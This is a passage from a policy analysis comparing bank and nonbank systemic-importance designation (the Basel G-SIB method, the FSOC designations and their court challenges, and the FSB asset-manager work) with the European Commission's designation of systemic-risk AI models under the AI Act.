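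BNP Paribas stood to benefit most because it had the highest surcharge in the banking union, according to Gulf Times' *European banks led by BNP to benefit from Basel rule change*. It dropped from the 2% to the 1.5% bucket in the list published that November, and no other bank in the union changed bucket that year. The adjustment probably explains the move, although other things were changing too. Fitch expected the newly included insurance subsidiaries to offset part of BNP's gain, according to Finadium's summary of the rating agency's analysis, *Fitch*.

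In the 2026 list, BNP is back in the 2% bucket, even though the EU's treatment halves its cross-border activity (Mok, 2026, *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity*).

It is less clear who inside the Committee pressed for the change, but EU lawmakers had wanted something similar for years. A 2019 directive on bank capital already required national authorities to calculate an additional score that excluded activity between banking-union countries, and allowed them to use it to move a bank to a lower bucket. The EU's version ignored such activity entirely, so the international figure of 66% looks like a compromise with members who were less convinced.

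### Did it fit the overlay's own principles?

The adjustment covers every G-SIB in the banking union and supervisors repeat it each year, so it is hard to call exceptional and is in effect a rule. SCO40 also mentions structural changes in the banking union under the periodic review of the method, not under supervisory judgment, which suggests that a different route was intended.

The Committee had dealt with an earlier problem by changing the formula. In 2013, it found that the substitutability category had a greater effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets, so it capped that category's score at 500 for every bank in the sample.

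The Basel Committee may have had a practical reason to avoid this in 2022. Each score is a share of the sample's total, so if business within the union no longer counted as cross-border, the total would shrink and every other bank's share of it would rise. Some American and Asian banks could have moved up a bucket because of a decision about Europe. A parallel score left their scores unchanged but gave them no similar relief. *Cross-border risk dominates 2022 G-Sib scores*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that cross-border activity was the largest contributor to the scores of 22 of 76 banks, including some in Canada, Japan and Singapore.

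The conflict with the rule about resolution regimes is more serious. The Committee said it was recognising progress in developing the banking union, and much of that progress consists of common supervision and a common way of handling failed banks. Supervisors are supposed to leave out arrangements of this kind.

One defence is that the Committee was correcting the definition of a border. SCO40 counts cross-border business partly because a bank with a wide international reach is harder to wind up. On this view, whether the French-Italian border still causes that difficulty is a question about what the indicator measures, and answering it does not require anyone to rate a country's regime. This is reasonable up to a point, but the answer still depends on whether the union's institutions would work in a crisis. The evidence on integration is also mixed. *Competitiveness of the banking sector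 and the single market in banking*, a European Commission staff paper from July 2026, has sections on evidence that the EU's banking sector is still fragmented and on the barriers to integrating it.

The adjustment does better on the remaining principles. It concerns the consequences of a failure more than its likelihood, and others can at least check the parallel score once banks publish the data. The reasons for the adjustment were harder to check. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest US banks, complained in *The unlevel playing field gets even steeper* that the public had no detailed proposal to comment on. The Forum was not neutral, because its members compete with the banks that gained, but a change that applies to a whole group every year deserves a consultation. The Committee opened a consultation on the G-SIB method in October 2026, which Mok reports could cement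 the European treatment.

### Other corrections and national add-ons

Other uses of the overlay are hard to find in the published lists. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that in 2025, Bank of America and the Chinese bank ICBC moved up to the 2% bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down to the 1.0% bucket. In 2026, apart from BNP, only the Japanese bank MUFG moved, from 1.5% to 1.0%. The Financial Stability Board attributed that year's moves mainly to changes in the size and structure of the banks' business, with complexity having the largest effect.

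The Basel Committee says on its website that judgment can leave a bank in a bucket that does not match its score, but it does not name the banks affected. Readers have to find them by comparing scores with buckets. The method depends on corrections being visible, so naming the banks seems an easy improvement.

National authorities make larger departures openly, by adding their own requirements. BNP Paribas has a separate French buffer for banks that are important within the EU, and only the higher of this buffer and its global surcharge applies. BNP Paribas (2026) gives the French buffer as 1.75% from January 2027 and 2% from January 2028. In 2027, the French buffer will exceed the bank's 1.5% global surcharge, so a lower global bucket would not reduce this capital requirement. The bank's return to the 2% global bucket in 2028 will not raise the requirement, because the French buffer will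 also be 2%.

The global bucket still affects another requirement, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of their risk. BNP expects its minimum ratio to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% in 2028 if nothing else changes. The €3 billion in the Halvern example is likewise a maximum, and a national buffer could cancel some or all of it.

The Federal Reserve calculates each bank's surcharge by both the Basel method and a stricter method of its own, then applies the higher result. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that the gap is the largest on record. Reforms the Federal Reserve has proposed could shrink the gap.

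Those reforms have divided the banks. The US method takes account of short-term wholesale funding, which is money that a bank borrows from large investors and may have to repay soon. It currently measures this funding relative to the bank's risk-weighted assets, a comparison the Federal Reserve has proposed dropping. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the proposal, while JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns. Banks lobby over formulas too, but a change to a formula affects all of them at once, so some have a reason to argue against the others.

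### Which limits would work for AI models

Some of these limits would work without a score. The Commission could require documented, verifiable evidence for every designation and record the results of a fixed set of tests before it hears arguments from the provider or anyone else. It could also keep its opinion of other countries' rules out of the designation decision. A developer in California may already have to publish a safety framework, but that does not make its model less capable. The Commission can deal with any overlap between the two sets of duties during enforcement.

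The body that proposes a designation could be separate from the body that decides on it only in some cases. When the scientific panel sends an alert, the proposal comes from outside the Commission. When the Commission acts ex officio, it both proposes the designation and decides on it, so review by officials who did not work on the file would be a sensible substitute.

The high bar is much harder to transfer. The Basel Committee can expect corrections to be rare because it trusts the score in nearly every case, and a bank with 125 points is close to the cut-off. Tarnholt-3, the invented model from the previous section, has 40% of the threshold compute, but this is weak evidence of how close it is to posing a systemic risk. If the Commission promised to designate such models only rarely, it would be guessing how often the compute threshold fails.

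An unduly lenient decision would also be harder to correct under the AI Act. When the global surcharge for a bank is too low, France or the United States can add to it. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so a member state that thinks the Commission has missed a dangerous model cannot impose the Article 55 duties itself. This is a good reason not to copy the standard used for banks, which is acceptable there partly because other authorities can go further.

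The material-difference test would screen out very few cases, because the AI Act has only one systemic-risk category and designation always changes a provider's legal duties. It would be more useful to ask whether those duties would change what the provider does. The Commission could still keep part of the rule on proof by requiring stronger evidence from a government that wants a developer from its own country spared designation.

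Banks below the cut-off also have to supply data, and this may be the most useful part of the method. Under SCO40, banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators, even if they are far from G-SIB status. The Committee's consultation could raise that figure to €350 billion and spare 24 banks from reporting, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*. The AI Act requires no similar public reporting for models below its compute threshold. A lower threshold just for reporting, perhaps a tenth of the present one, would help the Commission find models that might need its judgment.

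The Basel method partly supports giving AI models a score as well. Nobody has shown that a bank's complexity matters exactly as much as its size, but the equal weights are still useful, mainly because everyone knows what they are. The Commission could adopt a provisional score on the same basis and explain each departure from it.

But an AI score should not copy the way the Basel score compares banks with one another. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. Similarly, if every leading model became twice as good at helping people design pathogens, a score based on shares would not reflect the added danger. An AI score would need some fixed levels of capability that count as dangerous regardless of what other models can do.

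The banking-union case also shows how a correction can become a rule before the public is consulted. The Commission might, for example, support its decision to designate a small model with a second compute figure that includes a share of a larger model's training. Developers would soon plan around that figure, so the Commission should consult the public on it before using it again.

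## Designating firms case by case: the US record since 2011

Members of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) vote on which nonbank financial companies the Federal Reserve should supervise, rather than adjusting a score. They designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, but none of those designations was still in force by the end of 2018. FSOC has designated no company by this route since, but it has rewritten its guidance for doing so twice and proposed a third rewrite in March 2026.

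### What section 113 allows

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, lets FSOC designate a company under either of two tests. The first is met if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The second is met if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability, even if the company stays healthy. FSOC based all four designations on the first test. The second fits AI models better, since a model can do harm while working normally.

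The law lists ten factors that FSOC must consider. They include how much the company has borrowed, how much it relies on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, and how closely other regulators already supervise it. FSOC may also consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. As in Annex XIII of the AI Act, the factors have no weights. The list does not include how likely the company is to fail or what designation would cost, and much of the later argument has been about those two omissions.

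FSOC can designate a firm only if two-thirds of the voting members then serving vote in favor, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes. FSOC needs the same majority to cancel a designation, so a new Treasury Secretary can block further designations alone but needs other members' votes to cancel existing ones.

The company gets several chances to object. Under FSOC's 2012 rule, it first receives notice that it is under consideration and has at least 30 days to reply in writing. Once FSOC declares its evidence complete, it must propose a designation within 180 days or start again with a new notice. FSOC must explain a proposed designation in writing, and the company can then request a private hearing. Companies wanted a right to be heard in person, but the Act leaves the format to FSOC. FSOC must reconsider a final designation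 at least once a year. It can waive or change these steps in an emergency, although the company may contest the waiver.

A designated company can also challenge the decision in federal court, where a judge considers whether it was "arbitrary and capricious." In practice, the judge looks for gaps in FSOC's reasoning and doesn't decide afresh whether the company is dangerous.

### The three stages of 2012

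FSOC's first process began with numbers. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012), a company moved past Stage 1 if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and met any one of five further triggers:

- $30 billion of outstanding credit default swaps on the company (contracts that pay out if it defaults)
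- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
- $20 billion of debt
- assets worth at least 15 times its equity
- debt due within 12 months equal to at least 10% of its assets

Suppose a leasing company has $60 billion in assets and meets none of the first four triggers. If it has $7 billion of short-term debt, its ratio is 11.7% and it advances to Stage 2. If it replaces $1.1 billion of that debt with longer loans, the ratio falls to 9.8% and it no longer advances. It still could not be entirely sure of escaping, because FSOC used the thresholds only to decide where to look first and had reserved the right to examine companies that missed them. FSOC estimated that fewer than 50 companies would meet the thresholds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*.

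In Stage 2, FSOC studied those companies using public information and data their regulators already had. In Stage 3, it asked the remaining companies for their own data. Its guidance, parts of which it later regretted, sorted the evidence into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability were meant to show how much damage a company's distress would do. Leverage, liquidity risk (including the mismatch between short-term debts and long-term assets) and existing regulation were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to distress.

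FSOC also underestimated the work involved. Its 2012 rule put the reporting burden at 1,000 hours and $450,000 a year for all companies together. MetLife alone later hired a team of lawyers and consultants. Several commenters had asked for a cost-benefit analysis of the rule, but FSOC said it did not need one because the obligations came from the Act itself.

### Four companies in, four companies out

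The U.S. Treasury said in April 2012 that FSOC would work to make its first designations that year. They came in July 2013.

| Company | Designated | Votes against | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | None | FSOC cancelled it in September 2017, by six votes to three |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | None | FSOC cancelled it in June 2016, after the company had shed more than half its assets |
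| Prudential | September 2013 | Two | FSOC cancelled it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | One | A federal judge struck it down in March 2016, and the government dropped its appeal in January 2018 |

The case for designating AIG was the easiest to make, because the government had committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it in 2008. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, funded part of its lending with commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate borrowing. Money market funds held much of that paper. If GE Capital had failed to repay it, investors might have pulled their money from the funds, and other companies would have found it harder to borrow.

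The case for designating Prudential and MetLife was more speculative. Many life insurance and annuity contracts let customers cash in early. FSOC reasoned that if either insurer were in serious trouble, enough customers might cash in to force it to sell bonds quickly, pushing down prices and hurting other holders of similar bonds. Banks and other firms that had lent to the insurer or traded derivatives with it would lose money at the same time.

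Roy Woodall, the only voting member of FSOC whom the law required to have insurance expertise, voted against both designations. He thought FSOC was treating insurance policies too much like bank deposits and relying on a mass withdrawal scenario that had little precedent. Customers who cash in a policy often pay a penalty and lose cover they may not be able to replace, and state regulators can halt withdrawals. Edward DeMarco, then the acting head of the federal housing finance regulator, also voted against designating Prudential. The dissents don't prove that FSOC was wrong, but they show that it twice overruled its insurance expert on how an insurer fails.

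The outcomes differ more than the table shows. GE Capital comes closest to a success, since it sold businesses and relied less on short-term funding until FSOC agreed that it no longer posed the same threat. It is hard to say how much FSOC contributed to these changes, because General Electric's shareholders also wanted a smaller finance arm. MetLife likewise announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its US retail business, citing the burden of designation. It went ahead even after winning in court, which suggests that designation was not the only reason.

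Prudential, by contrast, had more assets when FSOC released it than when FSOC designated it. Size isn't the only criterion, and FSOC could point to further analysis of how customers and markets would behave. Still, the change in FSOC's view seems to have mattered more than any change in the company. AIG falls in between. It had become much smaller and simpler since 2008, but a good part of that change happened before FSOC designated it. President Obama had appointed all three members who voted to keep the AIG designation. He had also appointed Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, who voted to end it.

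### What the MetLife ruling said about judgment

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rejected the argument by the insurer MetLife that the Act didn't cover it, but she objected to the way FSOC had reached its decision.

FSOC had promised in its guidance to use three of its six categories to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. For MetLife, it assumed distress and used all six to assess the consequences. This is a defensible reading of the Act, under which the test is what distress "could" do. But an agency that departs from its own published guidance has to admit the change and explain it, and FSOC insisted that it had not changed its approach.

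She also found that FSOC had never properly estimated the damage. It added up what other firms had at stake with MetLife without estimating how much they would lose after collateral and other protections, or whether those losses would destabilise them. The guidance had defined a threat as something severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy, and showing that many large firms do business with MetLife does not establish damage on that scale.

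Finally, the judge faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that an environmental regulator could not ignore cost when a law told it to decide whether regulation was "appropriate". This is probably the most contestable part of the ruling. In section 113's list of factors, "appropriate" applies only to the extra risk-related factors that FSOC may add, and the cost to a company is not obviously a risk. FSOC also had a practical difficulty. The Federal Reserve had not yet settled the capital rules for designated insurers, so nobody could say precisely what they would cost MetLife, though their benefits were unknown too.

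The government dropped its appeal, so no higher court ruled on these points, and a district court's decision does not bind other judges. But any company that FSOC designates in future will cite the decision.

The first two objections could easily be raised against a decision under the AI Act. EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or give reasons for departing from them. If the Commission announced that it would weigh test results more heavily than user numbers and then designated a model mainly for its users, the provider would have much the same complaint as MetLife. The point about damage would apply if the Commission designated a model because 14,000 businesses use it, without asking what would happen to them if the model went wrong. Holding authorities to their published guidance also gives them an unfortunate incentive to keep it vague.

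### The guidance changes, and changes back

FSOC's approach has gone through the following versions. The comparison of the last three comes mainly from the proposal in the Federal Register (2026).

| Date | Where FSOC starts | Cost-benefit analysis | Likelihood of distress | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Individual companies, in three stages | Not promised | Three categories of evidence on vulnerability | Significant damage to the broader economy |
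| December 2019 | Risky activities, then companies only if that fails | Required | Assessed | Severe damage to the broader economy |
| November 2023 | Activities or companies, in no fixed order | Removed | Removed | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| March 2026 (proposed) | Risky activities, then companies only if that fails | Required | Assessed | Severe damage to the broader economy |

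The Act stayed the same throughout. The 2019 guidance took an activities-based approach, which means regulating a risky practice wherever it occurs before singling out individual firms, and it expected designations to follow only "in rare instances". It also dropped the numerical first stage, leaving two stages (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) took effect in January 2024 and removed the main obstacles to designation. Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, had said that a designation under the 2019 process could take six years.

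The likelihood assessment and the cost-benefit analysis matter most when combined. Suppose an insurer's failure would cost the economy $400 billion. Over ten years, Federal Reserve supervision would cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1.5% and cost $3 billion. The expected benefit is 0.5% of $400 billion, or $2 billion, so FSOC would not designate the company. If supervision instead cut the chance from 4% to 3%, the benefit would be $4 billion and FSOC would designate it. When FSOC assumes distress, as it did with MetLife, it considers only the $400 billion loss.

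Supporters of the calculation can fairly say that there is little point in burdening a company that is very unlikely to fail. The difficulty is in estimating the 2% and the 4%. The proposal suggests using market prices, accounts and academic models, on the assumption that the economy is already under stress. Such measures can look reassuring until very late. AIG had a double-A credit rating from Standard & Poor's until the day before its rescue. FSOC seems aware of the problem, because the proposal says it would not have to show that distress is "reasonably likely" and would use the assessment only to judge the benefits of designation. A company's lawyers could still dispute much of that assessment.

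### The proposal of March 2026

FSOC voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish the proposal. Sullivan & Cromwell read it as generally reinstating the 2019 guidance, but some of it is new.

The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* describes a "new pre-designation off-ramp". After a preliminary evaluation, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and give them time to act. The idea is not entirely new, since the 2019 guidance also had off-ramps before and after designation. It works well when the company can change the source of the danger, such as too much short-term debt, and GE Capital is a rough example. It would be harder to use for an AI model that anyone will soon be able to download.

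FSOC could also write to a financial regulator about a risk and ask for a written answer, within a set period, on what the regulator proposes to do, what effect it expects and when. This resembles the European Systemic Risk Board's act-or-explain rule. If FSOC does this, an activities-based approach would at least leave a record of who was supposed to act.

The proposal also widens what FSOC may treat as a risk to include "impediments to economic growth". FSOC would consider whether financial regulation is so burdensome that it slows growth and so endangers stability. This concern has some merit, because a stagnant economy makes debts harder to repay. But FSOC was created to identify where regulation is too weak, and it could use the same mandate to find regulation excessive. The proposal also drops "destabilizing activities" from the list of vulnerabilities on the ground that the term was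 poorly defined and circular, which seems right.

Comments on the proposed replacement guidance closed on 14 May. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), staff presented the comments to FSOC on 15 July, and FSOC was still working towards a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the next meeting on 29 September, does not list the guidance among the topics members discussed. No final version is publicly known as of early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance formally remains in place, although the council's members voted unanimously to propose replacing it.

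### The arguments for and against

FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) record members' reasons for their votes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four designations in quick succession had exposed the weakness of targeting individual firms, and that existing regulators usually understand a risk better. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argued that it is extremely difficult to predict how distress at very different companies would spread, so designation ends up "picking winners and losers". He also doubted that rules written for large banks would suit other businesses.

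Hill's last point is that the law gives FSOC only one remedy, Federal Reserve supervision, whatever the problem is. Even if FSOC was right about the danger from MetLife, bank-style supervision might not have reduced it. The AI Act's duties at least concern the models they apply to, but the Commission has the same problem on a smaller scale. A model designated for its reach is subject to the same four duties as one designated for the information it can give about pathogens.

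Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, went further than his colleagues. He considers designation a mistake in the Act itself that only Congress can correct. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, now has a vote on designations. He worked for MetLife during its designation and called the government's conduct among the "most egregious abuses of government power" he had seen. That work makes him unusually well informed about how a firm experiences the process, though hardly neutral.

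Industry groups mostly agreed with them. ICI, the investment funds' trade association, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act.

Opponents say the hurdles would make the power nearly unusable. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, Public Citizen and Sierra Club object that the proposal would make it harder to designate companies that endanger the financial system. Debevoise, a law firm with no obvious stake in that argument, similarly writes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

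The critics' case is stronger on timing than on any single requirement. Trying other regulators first and weighing costs are both sensible. But FSOC would have to identify the risk, give the regulators time to respond, decide that they had not done enough, evaluate the company, offer it a chance to avoid designation and complete the cost-benefit analysis, all before the formal hearing. The emergency exception helps only once an emergency is visible, when it may be too late for supervision to prevent much of the harm.

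### The 2026 audit

FSOC's own watchdog, the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), might have settled some of this. CIGFO brings together the inspectors general who oversee most of FSOC's member agencies. It set up a working group in March 2024 to examine the designation process and published its report, *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*, in July 2026.

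The auditors looked at the period from December 2019 to July 2024. They asked whether the 2023 guidance was good enough for responding to threats, how far members had been involved in writing it, and what difference it made compared with earlier versions. They interviewed officials, sent the member agencies a questionnaire and finished their fieldwork in December 2025.

Three months later, FSOC proposed to replace the guidance. The auditors then declined to answer the first question because they expected the revisions to change the process materially. Their reluctance was understandable, but the 2023 guidance was still in force when they reported, and it still is. If auditors postpone their assessment whenever FSOC proposes a change, and FSOC proposes one every few years, the assessment may never happen.

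They did report that FSOC had documented its work with members on the guidance, and they concluded from the agencies' answers that the process supported FSOC's responsibilities. The second finding is weak evidence because the agencies were assessing a process they had helped write. The 2023 guidance had also been in effect for only about six months of the audit period, and FSOC had not used it to designate any firm.

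The auditors found that the Nonbank Financial Company Designations Committee had held none of the about 18 quarterly meetings its charter required. FSOC explained that it had not identified or selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that two other committees, which met regularly, were watching for threats, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

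This would neatly solve the paperwork problem, but it would also remove the only regular occasion when officials must ask whether a company should be under review. The other committees may well ask that, but their job is to look for risks in general, and they could easily discuss a risk every quarter without considering a specific firm.

### Learning from error, or changing with the administration?

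The dates could suggest that FSOC's guidance follows the party in the White House. FSOC wrote its first guidance under Obama, raised the hurdles to designation under Trump, removed them under Biden, and proposed restoring them when Trump returned. Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2019 guidance, the 2023 guidance and the 2026 proposal. At the March 2026 meeting he said it was appropriate to set the bar "very high", although the guidance then in force did not set it that high.

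Some of the changes do look like learning. In February 2015, under Obama, FSOC adopted supplementary procedures for telling companies earlier that it was looking at them, after complaints that they found out too late to respond usefully. The 2019 guidance replaced those procedures but kept the emphasis on early contact, and the 2023 guidance kept it too, so the administrations seem to have agreed on this point despite their other disagreements. In the 2019 guidance, FSOC also responded directly to the MetLife ruling by promising the assessments of cost and vulnerability that the judge had found missing.

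The later reversals are much harder to see that way. To learn whether the 2019 hurdles were too high, FSOC would have needed to try designating a company under them, and it didn't. It also designated no one under the 2023 guidance, so the 2026 proposal cannot be a response to how that guidance worked. The market panic of March 2020 was arguably new evidence, because the Federal Reserve had to step in when investment funds and other nonbanks rushed to sell. But the panic involved many firms doing similar things, which can be used to support either approach. The officials in 2023 and 2026 reasoned mostly from the same four cases but disagreed about which mistake is worse.

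So FSOC seems to have learned something about how to treat a company, but rather little about when to designate one. This is perhaps to be expected, since MetLife could sue over its designation, but nobody sues when FSOC doesn't designate a company. There have also been too few cases to tell whether the financial system was lucky or never needed the power.

The Commission starts with the same handicap under the AI Act, because it has designated no model below the compute threshold. It could still make its approach harder to reverse when political priorities change. Guidelines are quick to rewrite, as FSOC's history shows, but the Commission can also write its approach into Annex XIII by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Annex XIII would be the better place to settle whether the likelihood of harm counts, or whether other remedies have to come first. Details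 such as which tests to run are better left in guidelines, because they will need to change regardless of who is in office.

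## Choosing between the firm and the activity: the case of asset managers

The activities-based approach that FSOC proposed again in March 2026 works only if officials can tell whether a danger comes from one firm or from something that many firms do. Regulators spent years on this question for asset managers, which invest other people's money.

### The 2013 report and the agency argument

FSOC asked the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, for an analysis to help it decide whether to consider designating asset managers. The office's *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013) described an industry overseeing about $53 trillion, in which ten managers had more than $1 trillion each. It listed four weaknesses: managers may crowd into the same risky assets, investors may withdraw suddenly, funds may borrow to invest, and a large manager may get into trouble. Only the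 last is mainly about particular firms, and the office proposed to analyse the industry by activity. However, most of the available data covered firms or funds.

The industry disliked the report (Flanagan, 2013, *Buy Side Assails U.S. Report on Risk*). Schwartz (2014), in *Controversial OFR Report Yields Some Valuable Findings*, writes that some legislators did too, though he found parts of it very useful. Peirce and Greene (2013), in *Office of Financial Research Study Titled “Asset Management and Financial Stability”*, criticised the office for not asking for public input. That seems fair, since the office admitted to large gaps in its data and asset managers could have filled some of them.

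The industry argued mainly that a manager acts as an agent. A bank that makes bad loans loses its own money and may be unable to repay depositors, whereas if a bond fund loses 10%, its investors lose 10% and the manager loses some fees. A separate custodian usually holds the assets, so a client can often change managers without selling anything. The IIF (2015), a trade association for financial firms, concluded that asset management is not prone to systemic risk, and that regulators should write targeted rules for any product or activity that proved to be an exception.

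This is a good reason to think that a manager's bankruptcy would do less damage than a bank's, but a weaker reason to think that the funds are harmless, because investors who bear the losses also have an incentive to leave before the others do. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of bonds for 100 investors with $1 million each. Twenty of them withdraw at the latest published price, and the manager has to sell bonds quickly at 95 cents on the dollar. It must sell about $21 million of bonds to pay out $20 million, so the other 80 investors lose about 1.3% each. If 50 investors leave, the remaining 50 lose about 5.3% each. Losses for those who stay therefore grow as more investors leave. This can happen even if the fund is small and the manager loses no money of its own.

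### The thresholds of 2014 and 2015

In 2011, the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to work out how to identify systemically important firms other than banks and insurers. The FSB and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, consulted the public twice on how to do this. The second consultation document, *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (FSB and IOSCO, 2015), gives both sets of size thresholds.

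| | January 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment fund | $100 billion of net assets | Either $30 billion of net assets with leverage of three times that amount, or $100 billion whatever the leverage; alternatively, $200 billion of gross assets unless the fund is not dominant in its markets |
| Hedge fund | $100 billion of net assets, or gross exposure of $400–600 billion | Gross exposure of $400 billion |
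| Asset manager | No threshold | $100 billion on its own balance sheet, or $1 trillion of client assets |

Gross exposure adds up all of a fund's positions without offsetting them against each other. A hedge fund with $20 billion of investors' money, $210 billion of bets on rising prices and $190 billion of bets on falling prices would have a gross exposure of $400 billion. Crossing a threshold would only have started a closer assessment. National authorities would have relied more on judgment in that assessment than the Basel Committee does for banks, because the data were patchy and the firms differed widely.

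The 2015 document also covered cases in which the agency argument fails. Some managers promise to compensate clients if a borrower doesn't return securities the clients have lent out. Some sell pricing or risk-management services that other financial firms depend on. A scandal at a manager could lead clients to withdraw from many of its funds at once.

The FSB and IOSCO did not intend designation to deal with risks common to the whole industry. But they conceded that research on how funds spread market stress mostly concerned funds in aggregate. More than a year after the first consultation, they were still asking respondents to describe situations in which a single fund would matter, because designating a fund would require such evidence.

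### The work on firms stops

On 30 July 2015, FSB (2015) announced that it would finish its work on asset management activities before completing the method. It would then return to any "residual entity-based sources of systemic risk", meaning dangers from particular firms that activity rules could not address.

In January 2017, the FSB published 14 recommendations from its work on activities (FSB, 2017). They covered funds that hold assets they can't sell quickly but let investors withdraw at short notice, leverage within funds, operational problems at managers, and securities lending. The FSB noted that funds open to withdrawals had generally not caused stability concerns in recent periods of stress, though it thought the risk might have grown. It also repeated that it would come back to particular firms. More than eight years later, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025)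 reported that the method "has not been pursued further".

Insurers followed a similar path, except that a list of them had existed. The FSB first named global systemically important insurers in 2013, suspended the exercise from 2020 and confirmed in November 2022 that it had ended. By then the International Association of Insurance Supervisors had replaced it with the Holistic Framework, which assesses risk across the whole sector. The FSB still considers whether risk is concentrated in individual insurers. Authorities therefore kept a way to identify a dangerous insurer after they stopped publishing names, whereas they had none for asset managers. The replacement has not been tested in a major crisis, since the FSB knew of no insurer crisis comparable to the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in 2023.

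### March 2020

When the pandemic reached Europe and the United States, investors first sold risky assets and then, in mid-March, relatively safe ones too, to raise cash. *Financial fragility in the COVID-19 crisis* (Falato, Goldstein and Hortaçsu, 2021) found from daily data that the average US corporate bond fund had withdrawals of about 10% of its net assets between February and March, compared with about 2.2% in 2013, the worst previous episode of the decade. Funds with hard-to-sell bonds suffered most, and their investors began leaving earlier, as one would expect if they were trying to get out ahead of each other.

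The withdrawals slowed after the Federal Reserve announced on 23 March that it would buy corporate bonds, and reversed after it expanded the plan on 9 April. The Federal Reserve would not buy bonds with more than five years to run, so Falato and colleagues tested whether the plan itself helped by comparing funds that held many eligible five-year bonds with funds that held many six-year bonds that met every other condition. The funds with five-year bonds recovered more strongly, so a general return of confidence in safe corporate bonds probably does not explain the whole recovery.

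Corporate bond funds were only one source of the stress in March 2020. The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) describes heavy withdrawals from money market funds and similar but milder pressure on some other funds. Demands for collateral, sales of US government bonds by investors who had borrowed to buy them, and dealers' limited capacity to absorb those sales added to the stress. The FSB thought it highly likely that the stress would have worsened significantly without central bank intervention. It also warned that the structures behind the turmoil were "still in place".

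Many respondents had told the FSB and IOSCO that forced sales by funds posed no global systemic risk. That claim is hard to defend after March 2020, although nobody can say exactly how much of the damage funds would have caused if central banks had not intervened.

### What designating managers could have changed

The proposed thresholds for funds would have missed nearly all of this. The average fund in Falato and colleagues' crisis sample had about $575 million of assets, or about 0.6% of the $100 billion threshold. Even the larger funds mostly had only a few billion.

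The threshold for managers is a more serious option. At the end of 2012, the five largest US mutual fund groups managed 53% of the money in fixed-income mutual funds, according to the Office of Financial Research. If authorities had designated those five and regulated how all their bond funds handled withdrawals, they could have covered about half the market. Supervisors would probably also have known more about which funds held the same bonds.

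The value of designating individual asset managers would have depended on the duties attached, which the FSB and IOSCO never proposed. Extra capital, the standard remedy for banks, would have done little, since in the example above the investors who stay bear the loss, not the manager. A useful duty would have been to charge departing investors the cost of selling. If the 20 who leave receive $950,000 each, the fund sells $20 million of bonds to raise $19 million, and the other 80 still have $1 million each. But this charge works just as well in a small fund, and if only five managers had to impose it, some investors would move to managers that didn't. SIFMA's asset management group, a trade body, similarly argues in a statement published by Mondo Visione that regulating activities distorts competition less than regulating selected firms.

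So the industry was largely right that designation was the wrong tool for bond funds, but it underestimated how much needed fixing. The rules on activities hadn't solved the problem either. The FSB had identified the mismatch between quick withdrawals and assets that are slow to sell three years before the crisis, but it later found that funds had not changed their design much in response to its recommendations.

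Reforms since then have again focused on activities. In 2021, the FSB proposed ways to make money market funds more resilient, and by early 2024 seven of its member jurisdictions had introduced new tools or adjusted existing ones. In December 2023, it revised its recommendations for other funds, with guidance from IOSCO on making departing investors bear the cost of their withdrawals. The FSB plans to assess by the end of 2028, almost 12 years after its first attempt, whether the revised recommendations have worked. In July 2025, it added recommendations on leverage that let each authority choose its own measures (FSB, 2025). In its own review, the FSB expects this freedom to make progress particularly hard to monitor. Nonbanks have come to hold 51% of the world's financial assets, according to American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024* (2025).

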